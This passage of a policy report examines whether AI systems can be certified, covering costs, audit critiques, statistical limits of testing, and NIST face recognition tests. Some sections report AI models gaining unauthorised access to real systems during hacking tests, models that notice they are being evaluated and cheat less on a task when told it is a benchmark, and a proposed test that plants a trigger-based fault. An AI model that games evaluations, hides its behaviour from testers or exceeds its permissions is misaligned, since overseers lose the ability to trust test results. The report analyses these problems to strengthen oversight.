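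The lack of legal power is the more serious weakness. The Congressional Research Service lists ways the American framework could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review could be too short. Even if a government found something alarming, it would have to rely on persuasion. Persuasion has worked reasonably well with the developers that volunteer, who want good relations with governments and fear the embarrassment of a disaster. It is least likely to work on a developer that is short of money and behind its rivals. The White House order also relies on existing budgets, so the testers may struggle even when developers cooperate.

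Legislators could keep most of the advantages by making access compulsory, as the EU already does for general-purpose models, while leaving release decisions to the developer. Such a law would have prevented developers from refusing CAISI access, and they would probably accept it more readily than a licence, though some would hand over only what it required. It would have helped Britain less in September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, because a British law could hardly apply to a model that nobody in Britain could use. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling in Britain later, but a developer under pressure from the US government might then choose to launch in Britain last.

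## The case against certifying AI systems now

In April 2025 two groups that seldom agree both opposed SB 813, a California bill on AI certification. An early version would have made a certificate a complete defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. This was later replaced by a weaker protection, a presumption of reasonable care. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's criteria were vague and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies, objected that people hurt by a badly certified product would lose their claim to compensation, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025).

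Industry bodies and free-market policy institutes argue that certification adds fixed costs, slows releases and protects large companies. Civil-society groups and researchers who study audits worry more about the people AI systems affect. They argue that an official mark would give false authority to an immature science and distract politicians from the harm to those people.

### Cost, delay and competition

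A company has to pay for a certificate before it earns anything from the certified product, and the cost depends only partly on the company's size. Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb such costs far more easily than start-ups, some of which might never enter the market. Lyons was criticising state approval before release, but the argument also applies to a voluntary certificate once customers expect one. Lyons also argued that companies designing their products around the same requirements would have fewer ways to compete.

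Delay can cost a small company more than the certification fee. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited a survey on the Common Criteria, an older scheme for certifying the security of IT products, which found that certification took six months to a year on average. A start-up with expenses of €100,000 a month would spend €600,000 during a six-month wait. Delay also harms users if the product is good. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, an opinion article from May 2026, warned that officials might reject a life-saving medical service on a hunch that it could later give bad advice. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public hears about patients harmed by an approved product but seldom about those whom a delayed product would have saved.

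The International Center for Law & Economics argues that waiting has "option value." Suppose a government accredits twenty laboratories in 2027 to run a test that newer models make obsolete in 2028. The laboratories will have bought equipment and trained staff, so they will have a reason to defend the old test. If the government had waited, it could have started with a better test.

Trade associations also say that almost nobody is qualified to do the work. In June 2026 two of them unsuccessfully asked the governor of Illinois to veto SB 315, a bill that requires audits of frontier AI developers starting in January 2028. NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) pointed out that the bill sets penalties of up to $3 million and calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which nobody has written for the safety of frontier models. The Computer & Communications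 Industry Association's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) said the state should first find out whether credible auditors exist and what standards they would apply.

The complaint about missing standards is fair. But the bill covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is inconsistent with NetChoice's further claim that start-ups would suffer most. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Their support suggests they thought they could comply, though it is also consistent with Lyons' suspicion that large companies can tolerate rules that would stop a smaller rival.

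### The cost for a small and a large developer

The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, estimated in 2025 that compliance would cost about €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites these figures in an attack on the EU's AI Act. The table applies them to two invented companies and assumes the large one pays the full amount for each of its 20 products.

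| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €2 million | €10 billion |
| Certified products | 1 | 20 |
| Annual cost | €300,000 | €6 million |
| Cost per €100 of revenue | €15 | €0.06 |

The small company's burden is 250 times as heavy. A start-up with a profit margin of 10% would make a loss.

The answer depends heavily on the cost estimate, however. BSI (2025), a British standards and certification company, lists a fee of €2,390 a day for assessing a quality management system as a notified body under the Act. Ten days would cost €23,900, or about €1.20 per €100 of the small company's revenue. Reaching €200,000 would take about 84 days at that rate. BSI's daily fee doesn't include the company's own preparation, and the assessor must also examine the technical file, so the true cost is probably between €23,900 and €200,000. Most companies with systems on the Act's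 list of high-risk uses can assess themselves and wouldn't pay a notified body.

Economists and officials had a similar argument before the Act passed. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes how Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, counted the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff left that cost out, saying that most companies making AI systems already had one. Both could be right about different companies, since a maker of medical scanners has had such a system for years but a three-person company with a new hiring tool probably doesn't have one.

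### False authority

The second group objects to what people would believe about a certified product, so subsidising the fee would not satisfy them. A government mark suggests that experts agree on what to check and how. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and over half did not specify the auditor's role. About two-thirds of the audits exist only as concepts or proposals, so the review is weaker evidence about the methods that commercial certifiers use. In 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology similarly thought that certifying assessors' methods might imply a consensus that did not exist, and would make it harder for firms to update those methods.

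A loosely written standard can mislead people. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) looks at audits of software that interprets DNA samples in criminal cases. According to the paper, an audit can arguably comply with a standard without achieving what the standard's writers wanted, which lends credibility to software that may not deserve it. Critics call this "audit washing". New York City's law on hiring software has a similar gap. It requires an audit for bias by sex and race but not by age, so a tool that rejects every applicant over 50 could pass.

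An auditor can also accurately test the wrong thing. American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and researchers reported in *Science* in 2019 that it predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as needing less help. It could still have passed a test of how well it predicted costs. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* warns that if an audit begins after an institution has chosen a system's objective, it "may certify an unequal policy". This is a strong reason to examine the objective as well as the predictions, but a certifier could do so if the criteria required it. The example therefore counts against narrow criteria more than against certification.

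The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2023 that companies accept audits because they can treat them as a business expense and leave their business models alone. It also argued that campaigners who concentrate on audits have less energy to push for firm limits on what companies may do. The institute noted that Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, had said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template. The EU's AI Act is at least a partial counterexample to the claim about campaigners' energy, since it bans some uses, such as social scoring, in addition to setting assessment procedures.

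Some of these critics want stricter assurance. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of replacing established safety engineering methods with vague ones of their own. They want AI models in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the same risk thresholds as the rest of the equipment. Since nobody can yet calculate a language model's chance of catastrophic failure, such a rule would keep many models out of weapons and power stations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, calls audits necessary but not sufficient, because developers do not always act on the results. Its *Going pro* (2025), published with the Center for Democracy and Technology, sets out ways to turn AI assurance into a profession.

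### What the sceptics would do instead

Lyons would rely mainly on lawsuits and companies' concern for their reputations. Each case would show which products and design choices injure people, and industry standards could develop from the judgments. Lyons admits that this is slower and messier than licensing. As evidence that companies already behave responsibly, Lyons cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back its Mythos model and share it only with a small group of companies so they could strengthen their defences. But that was one company's choice, and a rival short of money might choose differently.

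Industry bodies add that companies already have to obey existing laws. CCIA's *Comments on CT SB 5* (2026) lists consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and product liability laws, and NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Connecticut SB 5* (2026) cites Connecticut's unfair trade and data privacy statutes. These laws apply to a hiring tool that discriminates, but an applicant who never learns that software rejected her has little reason to sue. A public agency would therefore have to look for violations.

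The Business Software Alliance supports requiring companies that build or use high-risk AI to run risk management programmes and assess the effects of their systems. The companies would do this themselves, much as under the EU's internal control. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, asked Congress to pause AI regulation.

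Consumer lawyers and civil-society groups also favour liability, but a tougher form of it. The Consumer Attorneys of California want courts to still be able to decide whether a company that followed a standard took enough care. The Business Software Alliance asked legislators to state that not having an audit could not, by itself, establish negligence. A developer could then skip the audit without giving an injured customer an argument to use in court.

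The AI Now Institute prefers inspections in which a regulator investigates a specific breach of the law. Australia's competition regulator, for example, took the travel website Trivago to court for claiming to help people find the cheapest hotel rates. Experts examined the ranking algorithm and found that it favoured booking sites that paid Trivago more. A court later fined the company A$44.7 million. The regulator didn't need a general standard for a safe algorithm, because the law already prohibited misleading customers. This approach works less well for dangers that no existing law covers.

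The institute would also give outside researchers legal protection for studying a company's products in good faith, including by automatically collecting data from its website. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Such protection costs little and can uncover harms that a company's chosen auditor misses. The institute warns, however, that laws granting access to company data can let companies decide who counts as a researcher, and that they leave poorly funded academics to find the problems. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that affected people should help hold systems to account, which may place some of the burden of finding problems on them too.

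Legislators have adopted disclosure requirements more readily than any other alternative to certification. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. An earlier version would also have required an annual independent audit, but legislators removed that requirement. In Illinois, NetChoice asked as a fallback that only the audit section be struck out, which would have produced a similar law. Incident reports can reveal failures that no laboratory thought to test for. Without an audit, though, the state depends on the developer to notice an incident and describe it honestly.

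### How certifiers reply

Supporters of certification, like supporters of licensing, answer the case for liability by saying that courts act only after someone has been hurt. The Center for a New American Security, in a passage that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, expected that regulation of frontier AI would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. This argument is strong for irreversible disasters but weaker for a hiring tool, because a court can partly remedy its mistakes. Liability and certification can also work together, as long as a certificate doesn't shield the company from liability.

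Certifiers can lower fees for small developers by copying the discounts that other regulators offer. The US Food and Drug Administration charges $191,020 to review one type of application for a new kind of medical device, but $47,755 if the applicant is a small business, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Companies with receipts under $100 million may qualify, and those under $30 million may get a waiver for their first premarket application (Lachman Consultants, *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees*, 2026). The discount would cut the fee for a developer with $2 million in revenue from 9.6% of that revenue to 2.4%, but a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay only 0.002%. Fee discounts also don't reduce the cost of collecting the evidence, though public subsidies could pay for some of that work if taxpayers were willing.

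*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) answers the objection that the science isn't ready by proposing that certifiers start with what they can measure today and raise the requirements as methods improve. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by a member of Fathom, says that the field is "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs" and argues for independent verification partly for that reason. Demand for tests would probably attract people and money to the field, but it would be safer to raise that demand by paying for research and trial assessments before issuing certificates that the public might trust too much.

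The industry's complaint about auditors can also support regulating them. In a letter on another state bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors should be certified professionals who answer for misconduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how, which legislators can fix.

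Finally, companies will display badges whether or not the state issues any. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found in 2025 that certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, that their quality was hard to judge, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them. It also cited research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Without an official scheme, buyers still have to decide which badges to believe. The Business Software Alliance argues, however, that official recognition itself conveys credibility to customers and courts, so a government that recognises a poor assessor may do more damage than a private company selling a poor badge.

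### Which claims evidence could settle

England's school scheme could help to show whether certification drives out small companies. Officials could record what each applicant spends and count the small suppliers before and after the scheme begins. They would need to ask any small suppliers that left the market why, since a supplier may leave because its product was unsafe. Researchers can also test whether an official mark makes buyers trust a product too much. Measuring how well liability deters carelessness is harder, because many injured people never sue and companies often settle in secret.

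Whether audits take the place of stronger rules is also an empirical question, but nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without them. Other parts of the dispute concern values. A parliament has to decide how much market concentration to accept in return for safer products, whether some systems should exist at all, however accurate they are, and who bears the risk while researchers develop better tests. The delay that industry bodies ask for would leave most of that risk with the public, unless the law held companies fully liable in the meantime.

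## Whether tests can support what a certificate claims

Sceptics say that testing isn't yet good enough to support certificates. To judge that claim, suppose a laboratory sends the maths tutor 3,000 messages and gets no harmful reply. The result covers only one version of the tutor, one set of messages and one scorer's idea of harm, whereas a certificate that the tutor is safe for twelve-year-olds covers everything that pupils will type into it.

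Getting from the test result to the certificate's claim takes several inferences. The 3,000 replies have to be typical of what the tutor would say to other messages of the same kind, the messages have to resemble those that pupils send, and the scorer has to recognise harm. Somebody must then decide that the remaining failure rate is acceptable, which no test can do. Statistical methods work well for the first inference but help much less with the rest.

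### What a clean test proves

Let p be the tutor's true failure rate, meaning the share of all such messages that would get a harmful reply. If the laboratory draws its messages at random and the trials are independent, each trial has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, and the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out therefore satisfies

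(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n.

If an AI tutor gives no harmful replies in 3,000 trials, its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.1%. If pupils send it ten million messages in a year, up to 10,000 of those messages could get a harmful reply.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Possible failures in ten million uses |
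|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The "95% confidence" in these limits describes the method, not this particular tutor. A laboratory that used the method on many products would set the limit too low for at most about one in twenty. The tutor's true rate may be far below 0.1%, but the test can't distinguish a rate of 0.05% from zero. One failure in the test would raise the limit only from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

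Larger tests are affordable for a chatbot if software does the scoring, but they soon become expensive for AI agents that work for hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168 each, and at that rate 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000.

Some serious failures are also much rarer than one in a thousand. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That is roughly one in 47,000, and at that rate a batch of 3,000 tests would show no such incident about 94% of the time. The rate is only rough, because the transcripts weren't a random sample and the search missed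 some transcripts, among which Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

### When the bound fails

The 3/n bound depends on independent trials, and testers often break that condition to save effort. A laboratory can produce 3,000 messages by writing 30 and having software reword each one a hundred times. If the tutor nearly always treats the rewordings of a message alike, the laboratory has run the equivalent of about 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

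A developer who knows the test questions can deliberately train the product to answer them, and published questions can also end up in its training data by accident. In either case, a perfect score shows only that the product can handle those questions. In China, providers keep their own question banks, so they know the questions from the start.

A test will miss some failures if its questions are unrepresentative. Suppose the laboratory writes its questions only in English, but 1% of pupils' messages mix English with another language, and the tutor fails on 5% of those. Ten million messages would then include 5,000 failures that the test could not have found, however many questions it contained. The exact wording of a question also matters. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests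 5–20% of the time after minor changes that didn't affect the meaning.

Test conditions can have an even larger effect. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate of 21% is about 10,000 times the rate in Anthropic's search, where the models had been told they had no internet access. The exact ratio means little, because the models and the definitions of an incident also differed. But a failure rate describes a model under particular conditions, so a certificate that omits those conditions could be badly misleading.

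Robustness is a system's ability to cope with disturbed or unusual inputs. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the right disturbances to test depend on the use, the data and the model. The EU's planned standards are meant to cover every industry and are not yet that detailed, so the paper proposes adding standards for particular fields.

An attacker chooses messages deliberately. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who tries 3,000 different messages has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then post it online for others to copy. The average failure rate is then of little use, and a tester has to ask how much effort a skilled attacker would need to find such a message.

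Tests of dangerous abilities are also limited because they can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, hoping for a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement may be sound, but it relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic because the tests alone didn't establish a limit.

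### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, think regulators should state how much failure they will accept and then require statistical proof that a system stays below it. In the first of two stages, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of variation the system must cope with, such as glare on a camera lens or different phrasings of a question.

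Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They take δ from aviation, at one failure in a billion hours, and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, allowing for how often each occurs. In the second stage the developer runs the test:

1. The tester draws a random sample of pictures that the system classifies correctly as containing a pedestrian.
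2. Software makes many altered versions of each picture, all within ε, and records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer.
3. The software checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), rescaling them if necessary. If they do, the tail of the curve gives an estimate of how often an alteration would cause a mistake, even if no mistake occurred in the sample.
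4. The software averages the estimates over all the pictures and adds a margin for sampling error, using a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality.
5. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

A pass is meant to guarantee, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%, that the failure rate under conditions within ε is at most δ. The tester doesn't need to see inside the system, and anybody with access to it can repeat the test and challenge the certificate. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers, fairness, conditions outside ε or ordinary accuracy. The sample contains only pictures that the system already gets right, so the calculation would leave out a pedestrian whom the camera misses in perfect light.

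The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The sampled pictures and alterations must represent what the system will encounter, since random sampling can miss a narrow but disastrous weakness. The confidence scores must also follow a bell curve, and for language models they often don't. When researchers swapped single characters to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a bell curve, even after rescaling. In one comparison the estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answers, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until the scores fit the curve, or checking every possible input, which is infeasible for a large model.

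The number of pictures required is a more basic problem. At confidence level 1 − α, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n). With 3,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.2 percentage points, about 22 times the simple 3/n bound. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 billion billion pictures, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but in their own example it requires too many pictures to be practical.

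The evidence for the method doesn't cover such small probabilities either. In tests on networks of 300 artificial neurons, built to help aircraft avoid collisions, its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. An error of that size is far too large for a target of one in a billion. The braking system is also only an illustration, and Levy and Perl say that a full validation would need a real system.

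Their first stage is the more useful part, and a government could adopt it without the second. If the authorities had to replace phrases such as "effectively and reliably" with a figure before anyone ran a test, developers would know what to aim for and the public could debate the figure. Modest targets require a manageable number of trials. A laboratory could support a limit of 1% with 300 trials without a failure, or with about 15,000 trials if it used Hoeffding's inequality.

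### Models that suspect a test

Every calculation so far assumes that a system behaves in a test as it does in use. On 2 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by staying within its permissions when nobody seems to be watching.

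If the same share held in a run of 3,000 clean trials, the model would have had such a thought in all but 120 of them. Only those 120 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. For them, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 2.5%, not 0.1%, and even that assumes the 120 trials were otherwise typical.

This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it would have anyway. It may also have the same thought during real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and argues that it matters more than awareness itself. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to check whether Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. It found strong signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared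 with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice began the prompt by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A certifier using an obvious test could therefore have reported about a fifth of the cheating that a customer would see. peralice calls the work tentative. It used a single, rather artificial task,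 so neither figure measures how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

Developers and governments can also disagree about why test results have improved. After the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed over whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. A certifier would need to know which, because only better training would protect a customer. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

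A model's awareness that it is being tested does less damage to tests of what it can do. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network, so it has that ability whatever it thought about the exercise. A poor result is weaker evidence of what a model can't do, since a model that suspected a test might hold back. Awareness therefore most undermines reassuring results, which certificates depend on.

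### Face recognition, where government tests work

Governments have long measured some AI systems well. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was assessing face recognition as early as 2000, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), developers send NIST their software, at most once every four months on the main tracks. NIST runs the software on photographs that it holds itself. Developers have submitted more than 800 algorithms for the simplest test since 2017, according to Biometric Update.

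In that test, the software compares two photographs and scores how similar the faces are. The user chooses a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person fall short of it. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common. This trade-off is why Patrick Grother, who administered the tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage could express an algorithm's accuracy. To compare algorithms fairly, testers set the same false match rate for all of them. ROC (2025), which sells face recognition, advertises its false non-match rate at a false match rate of one in a million.

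A buyer can use such figures to estimate how many false alarms to expect. If a stadium compares 50,000 visitors with a list of 1,000 banned fans, it makes 50 million comparisons. At one false match per million, the stadium should expect about 50 false alarms a game, provided its cameras take pictures as good as those in the test. It can then decide whether it has enough staff to check them.

The tests have also tracked progress and exposed faults. IAPP reports that the failure rate for searches fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, and reported in 2019 that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A study of that size can detect differences that would not show up in a sample of a few thousand.

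General-purpose models lack most of what makes these tests work:

| | Face comparison | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether two photographs show the same person | Whatever a user asks for |
| Test data | NIST keeps the photographs and runs the software itself | Testers often send their questions to the developer's servers |
| Correct answer | Known for every pair of photographs | Often a matter of judgement |
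| Error rates | Two, with exact definitions | None that covers every use |

Testing face recognition software on a large scale takes little work when the tester already knows the correct answers. With single photographs of just 2,500 different people, a tester can form more than three million pairs, all of which should fail to match. The pairs aren't fully independent, because each photograph appears in many of them. Testing a chatbot takes more work because somebody has to write each question and judge each reply. Face recognition software also has little opportunity to behave better simply because it is in a laboratory, since its input is just a pair of photographs.

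NIST doesn't certify the algorithms that do best in its face recognition tests. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) states that naming a product does not imply that NIST recommends or endorses it. NIST (2019) warned that for at least 5% of images, the software often found the right person but with a match score so low that a human had to check the result. NIST publishes the error rates, and a police force or border agency has to decide whether they are low enough for its purpose.

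### Certifying one use at a time

Certifiers can recover some of these advantages by narrowing the claim. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside assessors certify individual AI systems while legislation catches up with the technology, and describes a pilot in the financial industry. Two of its authors, Ashley Casovan and Var Shankar, had led the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit whose certification scheme the Standards Council of Canada tried out in 2023 at ATB Financial, an Alberta financial institution.

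The RAI Institute assessed software that suggests which subject ATB's staff should raise next with a customer. It first adapted its questions to that use by studying the field, the likely effects on people and the views of experts. ATB then answered the questions and supplied documents, and another company, Fairly AI, helped test controls that needed more expertise. The institute scored the answers, and the system received a provisional certificate, according to the institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*.

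Adapting the scheme to the system's use clearly helped. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) says that the institute removed or changed about five of its roughly 100 questions. The institute also adjusted the scores it required, because some requirements didn't apply to a low-risk system that only advises staff. A single checklist for all AI would have wasted ATB's time on some points and might have missed others.

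The pilot is much weaker evidence that the certificate was accurate. The institute relied mainly on documents, and neither account gives an error rate for the software or compares customers' experiences before and after. The council did make a before-and-after comparison of ATB's results on a Canadian government questionnaire about the impact of algorithms, and the score for reducing risks went up. But the score measured the company's practices, and the pilot covered one company with no comparison group, so the results don't show whether any customer was better off.

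In a separate part of the pilot, the accounting firm EY assessed ATB's management of AI against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The assessors had trouble agreeing on what words such as "bias" and "organization" covered. Their biggest difficulty was establishing whether ATB had a complete list of its AI models, since some come inside software bought for other purposes. ATB is a regulated financial company with mature controls, so a smaller company could well find these problems harder.

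Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reported in January that the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, is to lead a Centre for AI Measurement with £10.5 million from the government. The centre will bring together regulators, companies and the AI Security Institute to develop and validate tools for assessing AI. It is a central part of the assurance fund from the 2025 roadmap.

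A measurement laboratory is a sensible choice because its staff are used to stating how uncertain a result is and checking whether two instruments agree, and tests of AI need both. But the centre is also supposed to bring assurance tools to market faster, and careful validation may slow that down. The centre's most valuable early product might be a public list of methods that didn't work.

### Results that would settle the dispute

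Sceptics and supporters could agree beforehand on some experiments, the most direct of which would compare certificates with what happens afterwards. Laboratories would test several AI tutors and state an upper limit for each one's failure rate. Later, people who didn't know the test results would score a random sample of real conversations, with pupils' names removed. Sampling from real use avoids the problem of unrepresentative questions, so 3,000 messages without a failure, each from a different conversation, would support a limit of 0.1% for that period. If the real rates exceeded the laboratories' limits for far more than one product in twenty, the sceptics would be right about those tests. If they rarely did, it would be hard to maintain that such products can't be certified.

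Another experiment would send the same product to several laboratories that didn't know one another's results. Frequent disagreement would mean that a certificate depended on the choice of laboratory. The organisers could also plant faults and count how many laboratories found them. For instance, they could train an AI tutor to give finished answers whenever a pupil mentions a certain football team.

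Testers could measure the effect of a model's awareness of being tested by adding or removing signs of a test at random, as peralice did, or by replaying tasks from real use. About 30 runs with the signs and 30 without would usually be enough to detect a drop from 34% to 7%, but detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.1% would take more than 20,000 of each. If the model behaved the same either way, ordinary tests would regain much of their value, at least until the model was updated and testers had to check again.

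None of these experiments would reveal much about disasters with a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. To be confident about those risks, evaluators would need evidence that a model lacks the necessary abilities or that safeguards outside the model would stop it. METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 suggests that evidence of missing abilities is getting harder to obtain.

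## What a certificate tells a buyer or user

A school that buys a certified AI tutor may see only a mark on the supplier's website. Even if the laboratory's tests were accurate, the school can't judge the mark without knowing which products applied and how many bad ones passed. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and older marks for websites and household goods show what happens in practice.

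### Why buyers need a signal

In 1970 George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose a safe AI tutor is worth £10,000 a year to a school, an unsafe one is worth £2,000, and half of the tutors on sale are safe. A school that can't tell which is which will pay at most the average, £6,000. If a safe tutor costs £7,000 a year to provide, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Only unsafe tutors remain, although schools would have paid £8,000 for one they knew was safe.

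*Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that buyers already discount every AI company's claims to be responsible, and that a company can't charge more for real safety work. In a survey it cites of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

A certificate helps buyers only if makers of bad products find it harder to get. Michael Spence worked out this condition for university degrees in 1973. Even a degree that teaches nothing useful can show employers who is able, but only if less able students find it harder to earn.

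Much of the difference between what a certificate costs the maker of a safe product and the maker of an unsafe one comes from the risk of failing the test. Say an application costs £20,000, a certificate brings in £50,000 of extra profit, and the test passes 95% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones. Before the application cost, the maker of a safe product can expect £47,500 of extra profit from applying. The maker of an unsafe one can expect only £15,000, so it has no reason to apply.

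### Working out what a pass means

Many developers don't know whether their product is safe, so some unsafe products will be among the applicants anyway. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a certified product is safe:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

If 700 of 1,000 products submitted for certification are safe and the pass rates are the same as before, 665 safe products and 90 unsafe ones pass, so 88% of certified products are safe. If only 500 are safe, 475 safe products and 150 unsafe ones pass, and the figure falls to 76%. The test is the same in both cases, so a buyer who knows only its accuracy can't work out how likely a certified product is to be safe.

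The certifier can raise these figures most by failing more unsafe products. If 70% of the products submitted are safe, cutting the pass rate for unsafe products from 30% to 10% raises the share of certified products that are safe from 88% to 96%. Passing every safe product instead of 95% of them would barely change that share.

Repeat attempts make a certificate less reliable. If a developer can submit an unchanged product three times, and the results are independent, an unsafe product has a 66% chance of passing at least once. The share of certified products that are safe then drops to 78%. A certifier should therefore require a developer to show what it has fixed before trying again, and should publish how many attempts each product needed.

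A buyer can't assume that a product without a certificate failed the test. Of the 245 applicants that failed at the first attempt, only 35, or 14%, were safe. But in a voluntary scheme, most products without a certificate may never have applied, and the 14% figure doesn't cover them.

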